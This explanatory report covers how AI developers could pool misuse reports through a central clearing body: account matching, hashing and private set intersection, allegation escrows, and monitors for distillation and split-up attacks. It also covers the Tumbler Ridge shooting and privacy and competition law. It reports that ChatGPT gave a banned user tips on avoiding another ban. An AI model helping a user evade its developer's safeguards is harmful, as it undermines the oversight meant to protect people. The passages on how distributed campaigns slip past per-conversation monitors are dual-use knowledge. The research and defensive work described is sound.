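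In the last row of the table, half of the 400 accidental card matches come from resellers of this kind. Those 200 pairs also share a network, while only 36 true matches share both details. The chance that a pair sharing both is a true match is therefore 15 percent, lower than when the analyst knew only about the card, because the shared network is evidence of a reseller here. An analyst who still multiplied the two ratios would put that chance at 99 percent.

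Statistical models can estimate how much fields depend on each other, but they need data that a new clearing body would not have. A cruder solution would be to count the card and the network as a single clue whenever they belong to a known reseller. The analyst could also record that two accounts use the same reseller without deciding whether they have the same user.

Another problem is that the method evaluates each pair of accounts separately, so one account can match several others. This is useful when one operator has hundreds of accounts, but it can also link unrelated people. If account A shares a card with account B, and B shares a network with account C, a program that groups all linked accounts will put A and C together even though they have nothing in common, and a few resold cards could make thousands of strangers look like one operation.

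### Linking accounts and judging guilt

Even if two accounts certainly belong to the same customer, that doesn't show the customer did anything wrong. A hospital's security tester doing legitimate work could alarm two developers, and the clearing body would be right to link her accounts.

The chance of guilt needs a separate calculation. Suppose a million people use models from three developers, and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, misuse the models. Each developer's monitoring flags half of the misusers and some of the innocent customers. If it flags 10 percent of the innocent customers, a misuser is five times as likely to be flagged as an innocent customer, so a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 5. If it flags only 1 percent of them, a flag multiplies the odds by 50.

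| Innocent customers flagged by each developer | Each flag multiplies the odds by | Chance of guilt after one flag | Chance of guilt after three flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5% | 93% |

With the weaker monitoring, about 12 misusers and 1,000 innocent people get a flag from all three developers. With the stronger monitoring, the number of misusers stays at about 12, but the number of innocent people falls to about one. A flag from one developer would be very weak evidence of misuse in either case, so pooling helps much only when the signals are good. If the clearing body waited for all three flags, it would also miss about 87 of the 100 misusers.

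This calculation also assumes that the developers' flags are independent. Innocent customers often set off several alarms for the same reason, as the security tester does. Suppose one in ten of the innocent people whom the first developer flags is a tester whose work also sets off alarms at the other two. About 1,000 innocent people then have three flags, and the 93 percent falls back to about 1.2 percent. A second developer's flag also adds little if that developer became suspicious only because the first had warned it.

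Misuse reports should start from much better odds than one in 10,000, because an employee has already reviewed each account and found no innocent explanation. The low figures are mainly a reason to avoid a more ambitious scheme, in which developers would pool weak signals about customers that no single developer suspects enough to report.

### Hashes

Developers may be able to compare identifiers without showing them to each other or to the clearing body. The simplest idea is for each developer to send a hash of a phone number instead of the number itself. As with images, identical inputs give identical hashes, so the clearing body can still find matches.

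Hashing gives very little protection, because anyone who has the hash of a phone number can compute the hashes of all possible numbers until one matches. A ten-digit American number has at most 10 billion possibilities, which is not many for a modern computer. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), a post by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), says the same guessing works for email addresses and IP addresses. Ed Felten, the FTC's former chief technologist, pointed out in 2012 that a computer could recover a hashed Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee, and the 2024 post says it now takes seconds.

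Longer phone numbers help less than one might expect, because an attacker wouldn't have to try them all. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) reports that Austria has over 500 billion possible phone numbers for about 9 million people, but the researchers worked out which blocks of numbers were in use.

A company that already has a customer's details can recognise their hash without guessing widely. The FTC accused the online counselling service BetterHelp of sending hashed email addresses to Facebook, which could match them to its own users and learn who was looking for counselling. A developer that received a list of suspects' hashed details could check it against its own customers in the same way. This would help it find misusers, but plain hashes would also reveal the suspects to every recipient that has them as customers.

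A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test guesses. The developers could share a key among themselves and keep it from the clearing body. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses this arrangement in the simpler of its two designs. The clearing body would see that two developers had sent the same code, but not which phone number it stood for. It would also learn how many accounts each developer had reported and how often each code appeared.

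That leak is useful because the clearing body needs to know how common a value is to estimate u. It could compare separate codes for the phone, card and network, and combine the results with Fellegi and Sunter's method. The shared key is the weak point, because if one developer leaks it or secretly works with someone at the clearing body, the phone numbers can be recovered by guessing.

A separate key holder can reduce this risk. The developer disguises the phone number with a random value, so the key holder can't read it, and sends it to the key holder, who applies the key and returns the result. The developer then removes the disguise to get the keyed hash, without ever seeing the key. The key holder can also limit the number of requests, so no developer can try billions of phone numbers.

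### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two companies find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One version, which *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) uses, relies on the fact that the order of two encryption steps doesn't matter:

1. Developer A converts each phone number into a value h and raises it to a secret power a. Developer B does the same with its own list and a secret power b. The arithmetic is of a kind that nobody can practically reverse.
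2. They exchange the results.
3. Each developer applies its own secret power to the values it received. A phone number on both lists ends up as h to the power ab on either side, so the two results match.

In this version, B can send A's values back with b applied, and A can see which of its customers are also on B's list. A learns how long B's list is, but not the other phone numbers on it. The method finds only exact matches, so a customer who changes one digit of an address will not match. It also gives a rare detail no more weight than a common one.

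Private set intersection can't stop a developer from lying about its own list. Arpaci and colleagues call this input substitution, and it works even against protocols that catch other kinds of cheating. A developer could enter the phone numbers of companies it wants as customers and see which ones match a rival's list. If the rival had entered all its customers, the developer would learn which of those companies buy from the rival. If the rival had entered only its misuse reports, the developer would learn which companies were under suspicion, and that could harm the companies more.

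Arpaci and colleagues extend the method to many participants and reveal an item only if it appears on at least a chosen number of lists. With a threshold of two, each developer uses the phone number and the shared key to define a straight line through zero, and sends an intermediary one point on it. Two reports of the same phone number give two points on the same line. Points from different phone numbers almost never line up with zero, so the intermediary can recognise a match without knowing the number. Each developer then learns which of its own items reached the threshold. Higher thresholds use curves that need more points to identify.

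In a test on network logs from 33 Canadian research and education institutions, with up to 144,045 addresses each, this method took 170 seconds, compared with several days for the best earlier method. Matching 20,000 reports from each of ten developers would be a much smaller job. Messaging apps have found private set intersection hard to use for comparing address books with billions of accounts, but a clearing body for misuse reports would not have to work on that scale.

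The Canadian institutions already pool their logs, though in readable form. Their network provider treats an outside address as malicious if it connects to enough institutions within a certain time. An earlier study found that this rule caught 95 percent of attacks on several institutions. It works because few outsiders have a legitimate reason to connect to the internal computers of many universities. But many people use two or three chatbots, so comparing developers' whole customer lists this way would mostly find ordinary users.

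### Allegation escrow

An allegation escrow holds a report unopened until enough other people have accused the same person. Project Callisto built one for victims of sexual assault at universities, who may not want to be the only accuser. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reports that 13 universities with over 100,000 students were using it. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report the crime as those who did not. Some of this difference may exist because survivors who look for the website are already more likely to report.

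An AI developer might use an escrow for a case it isn't sure about, such as that of the scientist who used Claude to design venom toxins. If another developer filed a matching report, neither would have known of the other's suspicion when it filed, so the two reports would be better evidence than if one had prompted the other.

Arun and colleagues let each accuser choose the minimum number of matching reports, including their own, that must open together. Suppose three developers report the same customer and choose thresholds of two, three and five. The report with a threshold of five can't open because there are only three reports. That leaves two, which is too few for the report with a threshold of three, so none of them open. If a fourth developer files with a threshold of three, the reports with thresholds of two, three and three open together, and the one with a threshold of five stays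 closed. Developers could choose a low threshold for a suspected ransom attack and a higher one for a strange question about chemistry.

With an ordinary escrow, everyone has to trust the organisation that runs it. Arun and colleagues divide the encrypted reports among several independent organisations, so that no minority of them can read a report early. In exchange for speed, they accept that their system sometimes reveals a match before the reports reach their thresholds.

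All escrows are open to probing, in which someone files a false report to find out whether other reports exist. A developer could report one of its own large customers to learn whether a rival suspects it too. Arun and colleagues try to deter this by revealing who filed a report whenever it opens. That should work fairly well with a handful of well-known companies, as long as someone investigates reports that look false.

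An escrow also works only if the accusers identify the same person in the same way. Students can name their attacker, but each developer may have only a disposable email address. If the toxin scientist used a different address with each company, the reports would not match and both would stay closed.

### Matching by behaviour

An operator who changes every phone number, card and network may still use the accounts in the same way. Anthropic noticed that accounts it traced to DeepSeek sent requests at coordinated times and in identical patterns, though they also shared payment methods. In some of its distillation cases, other companies had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own services, which helped Anthropic identify who was responsible.

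*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tries to automate this kind of detection within a single service, using only the times at which requests arrive and answers finish. Accounts that share one program's work tend to take turns, while separate people are active at unrelated times. Khilar gave the method a fifth of the accounts in a group and had it rank all the others by how likely they were to belong. For several kinds of program, a random remaining member ranked above a random outsider at least 92 percent of the time, after no more than 20 minutes of traffic. However, as Khilar writes, "Timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why." A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts therefore looks the same as an abuser.

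Matching accounts by the subjects they ask about has a similar problem, because honest users often ask about the same things at the same time. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to a chatbot with the same questions. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested a monitor that looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests. On real chats with simulated distillation campaigns mixed in, it caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with about 2 percent false alarms, but the campaigns made up at least 14 percent of the accounts in those tests. When the share was 2.5 percent or less, which is more realistic, no version was both sensitive and reliable. Customers who were only testing a model's mathematical ability from several accounts set off the alarm as often as distillers did.

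The monitor was much better at finding the rest of a campaign when it already had some of the accounts. Given 30 percent of them, it recovered 96 to 100 percent of the whole campaign, though it was also told the campaign's size. This suggests that a clearing body could use a phone number or card to match accounts and tell the second developer which ones it found. That developer could then search its own records for others that behave the same way, without either company having to share prompts.

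Other monitors look directly for harmful work that someone has divided into innocent-looking pieces. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model review the suspicious groups. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 66 percent of attacks, compared with 55 percent for a monitor that reads one conversation at a time. Both wrongly refused about 1.5 percent of harmless conversations. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse about 15,000 of them, and attacks would probably make up a much smaller share of its traffic than in the simulation.

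*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a system that keeps a checklist of the attack components each user has obtained and raises an alarm when enough of them are checked off. Two developers could in principle combine their checklists for one person without exchanging any conversations. They would first need to know that it was the same person, and *Magnet* leaves even the problem of linking one person's accounts at a single company to future work. The developers would also have to keep checklists on customers who had so far done nothing suspicious.

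The defences in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) likewise depend on a stable identifier. The paper suggests stronger payment or identity checks to make throwaway accounts harder to obtain. These checks would also help cross-matching, because people who find it hard to replace an account are more likely to keep the same details.

### Matching by text

When accounts share no identifiers, the central body could compare what their users wrote, but this works poorly for some operations. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) links accounts in influence campaigns through the apps they used to post. In one case study, the researchers decided against comparing the text because the posts covered many subjects over a long period. An influence operation that uses one model to write articles about mining and another to write posts about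 an election could be just as hard to match by its text.

Language models have made text matching much more powerful. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used them to match online profiles that belonged to the same person. At best, the method found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. But for people who posted in different film discussion groups on Reddit, it found only 2.8 percent of the true matches when 99 percent of its proposed matches had to be correct.

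In most of these tests, everyone on one list also appeared on the other. In the example of the two developers, at most 200 of the 20,000 accounts on each list have a counterpart. If the method did as well as in its best test, it would find 136 of them. But in that test it also matched about 7.6 percent of people incorrectly. At the same rate, it would add about 1,500 false matches for the 19,800 accounts with no counterpart, and only about 8 percent of its matches would be correct. A stricter threshold would remove many of the false matches along with some of the true ones.

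Developers could share a text equivalent of a perceptual hash instead of the text itself to protect their customers, but others might be able to reconstruct the text from the hash. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) found that all the commonly used perceptual hashes for images were vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the picture, and concluded that the hashes are almost as sensitive as the original. Developers would therefore have to test text hashes before treating them as anonymous.

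Removing names from the text isn't a reliable safeguard either. Lermen and colleagues gave a language model with web access partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists who had described their research to Anthropic. The model appears to have identified nine. Someone could identify the writer of a prompt in a misuse report in the same way, especially if the prompt describes an unusual research project.

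## What happens after a match

A match tells the clearing body that two reports probably concern the same people, and somebody then has to decide what to do about it. Suppose that the fictional Larkfield AI's report on the bank fraud has matched one from Otterby, another invented developer, whose customer built a login page for the same domain. The case could go through some or all of these steps:

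| Step | What the clearing body does | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Review | An analyst reads both reports and looks for an innocent explanation | Neither developer learns anything |
| Question | The analyst asks Otterby whether the customer seemed to know what the page was for | Otterby learns that somebody is interested in its customer |
| Warning | The body sends the domain and the web template's hash to every developer | All developers learn of the fraud, but not who is behind it |
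| Referral | The body passes both reports to the police, or to an intelligence agency if a foreign state seems to be involved | The authorities learn the suspects' identifiers |
| Closure | The analyst records how the case ended | Both developers learn the result, if the authorities allow it |

Even a carefully worded question reveals some information. So few companies train frontier models that Otterby could probably guess who else has filed a report, and it might ban the customer before the analyst has finished. The clearing body could hide its interest by also asking routine questions about reports that have matched nothing, but this would mean extra work for everyone.

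Warnings should reveal as little as possible. A developer that searches its records for the domain will find people who worked on the fake site. If the warning also includes the phone number, every developer learns that the number's owner is a suspect, even though Larkfield doesn't know who the owner is.

A referral doesn't automatically give the police the conversations. Under its current policy, OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 208 of 299 ordinary requests and one of ten emergency requests. Fraud would rarely count as an emergency, so detectives would probably need a subpoena or a warrant to read what Larkfield's customers wrote.

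### Why developers need to hear back

Larkfield's staff may spend a day on a report and then hear nothing. They can't tell whether investigators used the phone number to solve the case or never read it. After fifty such reports, their manager may well assign fewer people to the job, and those people may start leaving the optional fields blank. Most banks already get this little feedback on the reports they send to financial intelligence units.

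Feedback seems to help, though the evidence comes from only a few cases. Banks in the Fintel Alliance filed 568 reports after working out with AUSTRAC what to look for, and xAI added missing details to its child-safety reports after NCMEC explained what was wrong with them. A clearing body could tell each developer within a month whether a report had matched and which fields the analyst had used. News of an arrest would take longer, and an intelligence agency might never send any.

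Feedback can also distort the evidence. A developer that hears of a match may look at the customer again, find something else and file a second report. The form should have a box to mark reports prompted by a warning or feedback, so that analysts don't mistake them for independent suspicions.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

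O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They found a breach of OpenAI's rules but no "credible and imminent planning", which a referral required. Bélisle-Pipon (2026) writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure* that the conversations involved scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees knew about the conversations, and some wanted to contact the police.

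After the ban, she returned to ChatGPT with a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not discover this account until her name became public. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, refers to "various accounts", while O’Leary mentions only one more. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), which summarises a *Mother Jones* investigation, ChatGPT gave her tips on avoiding another ban.

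OpenAI had loosened its criteria by the time of the letter. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June account if it found it today. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In March the minister also asked the company to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

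OpenAI made over 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria changed the number of referrals. It plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

No Canadian law required OpenAI to contact the police. Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures or be forced to* (2026) reported that ministers told the company in February to improve its safety measures or face legislation. In June the government presented Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The text published by the Parliament of Canada still contains no duty to report a dangerous user. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill requires the chatbot to break off the conversation and direct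 the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person.

The bill would also require each company to submit a plan telling a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria it uses for notifying the police, "if any", and how often it has done so. The plans could not contain personal information, so the commission could compare companies' standards but not their customers. Later regulations could add duties for emergencies. On 5 December the bill was still in committee, with amendments to follow in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). British Columbia wants to go further and has asked for changes to the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026).

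### What a central body would have added

Cross-matching would probably have added nothing, because there is no public evidence that the attacker used any company's model other than OpenAI's. Even the second account was in OpenAI's records.

A central body might have helped by giving a second opinion. OpenAI's staff disagreed about the risk, and a developer in that position might be more willing to send a case to outside specialists than to the police. The specialists could have read the conversations in the summer of 2025 if the threshold for sending them had been lower than OpenAI's threshold for a referral to the police.

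They would have needed more than the conversations, though. Diab writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the attacker well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, and she had been in hospital involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, and the lawful owner petitioned to get them back.

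The useful match in this case was therefore between OpenAI's records and police records. If the account details were good enough to identify the user, a clearing body with an FIU's access to police records might have noticed that she had written about gun violence and lived in a house from which officers had removed guns. An industry group would be unlikely to get such access, and many people would object to a government body having it.

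Nobody knows whether this would have prevented the attack. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and earlier interventions by people who knew much more than OpenAI had not been enough.

### The dispute over wider reporting

Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist, wants the law to set a threshold for referrals, and wants an independent commission of trained threat assessors to take the severe cases. He argues that OpenAI's employees made a clinical kind of judgement they weren't trained to make. The ban dealt with the company's liability but did nothing to help someone who was expressing violent ideas. Trained assessors could also respond with something milder than a visit from armed officers. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* proposes a similar tipline for the United States, modelled on NCMEC, where experts would screen reports before the police saw them.

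Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, considers a commission of this kind and compares it to Canada's FIU. He accepts that it could reduce over-reporting and would be more accountable than a private company. But it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and on fragments of text from people who may be writing a crime novel or venting anger. Even clinicians who know a patient's history find violence hard to predict. If companies had a legal duty to report, Diab expects that they would send the police many ambiguous cases and that users would stop confiding in chatbots. He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with the police and mental health experts.

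Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, agrees that, in hindsight, it would have been better to report the account than only ban it. But he opposes a lower threshold because it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and would presumably extend to emails and documents stored online. He would instead make companies publish their standards and annual totals. Bill C-34 comes close to this on police referrals, although Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, criticises it for leaving about 50 key decisions to the cabinet and a commission that doesn't exist yet. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a civil-liberties group, goes further in the *Epoch Times*, where he fears that unclear duties and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue will push companies to send false alarms to the police.

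Diab's point about missing context is a strong argument against leaving the decision to a company, but a weaker one against a body that could consult police records. Whether his worry about overload is justified depends on the threshold. OpenAI's two referrals a day are few compared with the roughly 700 reports a day it sent NCMEC in the first half of 2026. However, those referrals are voluntary, and American reports of child sex trafficking roughly quadrupled after they became compulsory.

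The privacy objection is the hardest to answer. Developers already scan conversations, but a central body would increase the number of conversations sent outside the company.

A threat of violence also can't wait for a second developer's report. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Claude user who, on a Friday afternoon in August, claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday morning. Sending such a case through the central body first would add to the delay, so in an emergency developers should contact the police directly and inform the body afterwards.

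### When a match is wrong

The man in that case told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. If he was joking and Anthropic's report had gone to every other developer, he could have lost access to ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Claude over one conversation, perhaps without learning why.

Sharing makes this kind of total exclusion much more likely. If four developers each wrongly ban one customer in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a trillion people who use all four services would lose access to every one. If each developer copies the others' bans, about four in 1,000 would lose access to all four, because every mistake spreads to the other three developers. In practice, their mistakes would overlap somewhat even without sharing, since a security tester's activity may look suspicious to all of them.

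Banks can exclude people this way without a formal blacklist. Singapore's regulator lists closed accounts among the achievements of COSMIC, its platform for sharing suspicions. A bank that learns of another bank's doubts about a customer gives up only a small profit if it closes the account, but risks a large fine if it doesn't. A developer whose customer pays perhaps $20 a month would make a similar calculation, especially after Tumbler Ridge.

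Innocent people would probably suffer most from such bans. The operator of the virus research platform was back within days of a ban, and criminals can use disposable email addresses or stolen keys. A freelance programmer who signed up with her real name and her only bank card can't return so easily. If a business whose product runs on the model is wrongly banned, its users lose the service too.

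### Safeguards and their costs

The most important safeguard is that a match alone should never close an account. Before closing one, each developer should review what the customer did on its own service and find a breach of its own rules, as companies in the Lantern programme are supposed to do. This review takes time, during which a real fraudster can keep working, and the developer may already have deleted the conversations. Temporarily blocking one risky activity, such as writing messages in bulk, would do less damage than a ban if the warning proved wrong.

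People should also review matches before the clearing body sends any warning about a customer. In the example of two developers with 20,000 reports each, 520 pairs of accounts shared a payment card. At three hours a pair, one analyst would need most of a year to check them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. Overworked reviewers may start approving whatever the computer suggests, so the body could add known false matches to the queue and check whether reviewers catch them.

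Reports that match nothing should expire. Bill C-34 similarly requires social media companies to keep content that incites violence for a year after removing it and then destroy it, unless a legal order requires otherwise. A short limit protects innocent people and prevents false matches when a phone number passes to a new owner. But a six-month limit would have erased a report on the Tumbler Ridge attacker about two months before the shooting.

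If a developer finds that it banned someone by mistake, it should withdraw its report, and the clearing body should tell everyone who received it. The body would need a log of recipients, and each recipient would have to reverse any action it took because of the report. The police might keep their copy anyway. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in half a year, so withdrawals could become routine even if few of those bans had led to reports.

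Appeals are harder to arrange, because telling a real suspect about a report could ruin an investigation. Bill C-34 suggests a partial solution. A social media company that removes an intimate picture posted without consent must tell the person who posted it and hear their side, but when it tells users what it has done about flagged content, it must not mention any report to the police. The bill gives banned chatbot users no similar right to a hearing.

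A clearing body could appoint an independent reviewer to read any file on the customer's behalf, correct mistakes and send the same reply whether or not a file existed. But the customer would still be arguing against evidence they couldn't see, and a successful appeal could reassure a criminal that nobody was watching.

Outside auditors could recheck a random sample of matches every year and publish the share that were wrong. If they found ten errors in 200 matches, the true rate would probably be between 2 and 9 percent. Counting successful appeals would give too low a figure, since people who don't know about a match can't challenge it. The auditors would have to read some private conversations, which is a reason to keep the sample small. They would also struggle to count the misusers the body had failed to match, because nobody has a list of them. Without that count, the body could have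 an excellent published error rate while missing most misusers, simply because it issued very few warnings.

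## Privacy, competition and disclosure law

In the fictional bank fraud example, Larkfield AI's report includes a phone number, a network address and one sentence that a customer typed. If Larkfield is an American company, it can probably give the phone number to a competitor, but it needs a legal exception to give it to a government agency. It may not be allowed to give the customer's sentence to either. A statute sets out what banks can share and with whom, but an AI developer has to work through several laws, most of which Congress wrote before chatbots existed.

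### Why a bank's report is not a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and officers looking for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant. Banks and their customers relied on it to challenge the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, but the Supreme Court upheld the act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) says the court gave weight to three features of the act. The act gave the government no direct access to records without legal process, it covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

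That case was about record-keeping and routine reports of large transactions, not suspicious activity reports, which took their present form two decades later. Two of the justices who voted to uphold the act warned that a much broader duty to report would raise serious constitutional questions, since people's payments can reveal their beliefs and associations.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators had obtained a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips from his banks without a warrant. The US Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and their staff saw it in the ordinary course of business. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In 1979 the court applied it to the phone numbers a person dials.

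If the third-party doctrine applied to chatbots, a developer's report would be no more of a search than a bank's. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to a week of location records from a mobile phone company. It reasoned that such records reveal far more than cheques do, and that people don't really choose to share them, because they need a phone to take part in modern life.

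In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had made Google search its location data for every phone near the scene. The government argued that the data covered only two hours and that the suspect had turned on the tracking himself. The court rejected both arguments and held that the police had carried out a search. It compared the location records to emails and documents that "a user reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. It left the older rulings on bank records and dialled numbers in place.

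A chatbot conversation seems closer to an email than to a deposit slip, and it may include the user's illnesses or marriage problems. The courts have not settled whether police need a warrant to obtain one. Perkins Coie, a law firm, calls it an open question, while EFF, a digital rights group, is sure that they do. On the other side, Fallon cites a 2025 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. That ruling came before *Chatrie*, which casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Best Lawyers reports that federal investigators used a warrant the first time they are known to have asked OpenAI for a user's ChatGPT history.

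A clearing body should therefore assume that the Constitution protects what users write. The details it would use for matching are less likely to be protected, because a phone number or payment card looks much more like the records in the 1970s cases.

### Reporting and searching

The Fourth Amendment limits the government, not private companies. If Larkfield chooses to scan conversations for fraud with its own software, the scan is not a government search. The law on child abuse images relies on this distinction. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies must report the images they find but are free not to look for any.

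The same reasoning could probably support a law requiring developers to report misuse they had already discovered, but a law requiring them to scan every conversation would be much more vulnerable to challenge. American banks, by contrast, must run programmes to detect suspicious activity. *Miller* makes that requirement easier to defend, because customers have little constitutional privacy in the records the banks examine.

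As de Mello Barreto points out, a duty to report only the misuse a company finds may encourage it to stop looking. A developer could also move its models onto users' own devices or process requests in encrypted form, and would then have nothing to report.

*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) creates a further problem for a clearing body. AOL's software had flagged one of four images attached to a man's email as a match for a known abuse image. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. The appeals court held that NCMEC, although nominally a private charity, was a governmental entity or at least acted as the government's agent, because Congress had given it special law enforcement duties and powers. It also held that opening the email was a search, because the analyst had looked at more than AOL had. The prosecution could still use the evidence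 in the end, because NCMEC had acted in good faith.

The Fourth Amendment might therefore still apply to the clearing body if it were set up as a charity, especially if the law required developers to report to it. Its analysts could probably read whatever a developer's employee had already read, but they might need a warrant to read the rest, so each report should record which passages an employee has read.

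The body would also have to be careful about what it asks developers to do. If it asks Otterby, the other invented developer, to search its customers' prompts for the fake bank's domain, a court may decide that Otterby searched on the government's behalf. The request also resembles the one in *Chatrie*, since it uses a clue to search everyone's data for a suspect. Paul Ohm, a law professor, expects such "reverse searches" to spread to chatbots and thinks they probably violate the Fourth Amendment (Stanford CIS, 2026).

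The safest approach is to send the domain to every developer as a warning and let each decide whether to look, with no penalty for declining. The body could use a subpoena to get account details and a warrant to get conversations. These limits would make the body slower and weaker than an FIU in the cases where it most needs to request information, such as the influence operations in which one company saw only harmless-looking requests for pictures.

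### The Stored Communications Act

A developer that wants to report voluntarily must also consider the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what communications companies may disclose about their users. Congress wrote the act for email and for firms that processed other businesses' data, so it is unclear whether it covers chatbots.

The act covers services that let people send and receive messages, and services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot fits the second description fairly well, but the developer is also the recipient of the user's messages, and the act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. The rule for data processors protects content only if the company may not use it for other purposes, and some developers reserve the right to train models on conversations. Stanford CIS argues that the act nevertheless protects both the prompts and the model's answers,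 and a cautious developer would assume that it does.

If the act applies, the recipient makes a large difference:

| | Rival or private clearing body | Government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number, payment card, network address | Allowed | Needs an exception, such as legal process or an emergency |
| Prompts and answers | Needs an exception, such as consent | Needs an exception, such as a warrant or an emergency |

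A private clearing body could therefore collect identifiers more easily than a public one. But it would still have to pass them to the police, and *Ackerman* suggests that courts might not treat it as private for long.

Some of the exceptions could help. One allows disclosure with the customer's consent. A developer could seek that consent through a clause about misuse reports in its terms, although courts may doubt that people agreed to something they never read. Another exception lets a company disclose content to protect its own rights or property. This would help a developer report people who copy its model, but not customers who defraud pensioners.

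The third exception is for emergencies. A company may disclose content to a government body if it believes in good faith that there is "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" and that the disclosure can't wait. Van Dort stresses that the act permits this but doesn't require it. A ransom attack that has shut down a hospital would probably qualify. Larkfield's bank fraud would not, and neither would the case of the scientist who designed venom toxins, unless there was some sign of a planned attack. The exception covers only disclosures to the government, so it would not let a developer send the conversation to a competitor.

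Congress has already written NCMEC into the act as a permitted recipient of child-safety reports, and it could add a clearing body for AI misuse reports in the same way.

### Sharing between competitors

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright but judge most exchanges of information case by case, looking at what the companies shared, how recent it was, how few competitors there are and whether customers benefited. Rivals that share future prices or product plans face the greatest legal risk. Few companies compete in frontier AI, which makes any exchange between them look worse.

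Under competition law, a joint boycott is a greater risk than the sharing of reports itself, since a misuse report identifies customers but need not mention prices. Suppose three developers agree to ban anyone whom one of them bans, and the first customer banned is a start-up training its own model. The start-up could argue that its competitors had conspired to shut it out, and under American law it could claim three times its losses. The developers' best defence would be that each had examined its own records and decided alone.

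In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, said in a joint statement that the law should not prevent companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats. Such information is usually technical, like the signature of a malicious file, and reveals little to rivals about prices or business plans.

The statement appears to still be in force. The agencies withdrew their guidance on healthcare information in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, but neither withdrawal covered it. Hersman cited it as a precedent in July 2026. But the statement doesn't bind courts or stop a customer from suing, and it was not written for lists of suspected fraudsters.

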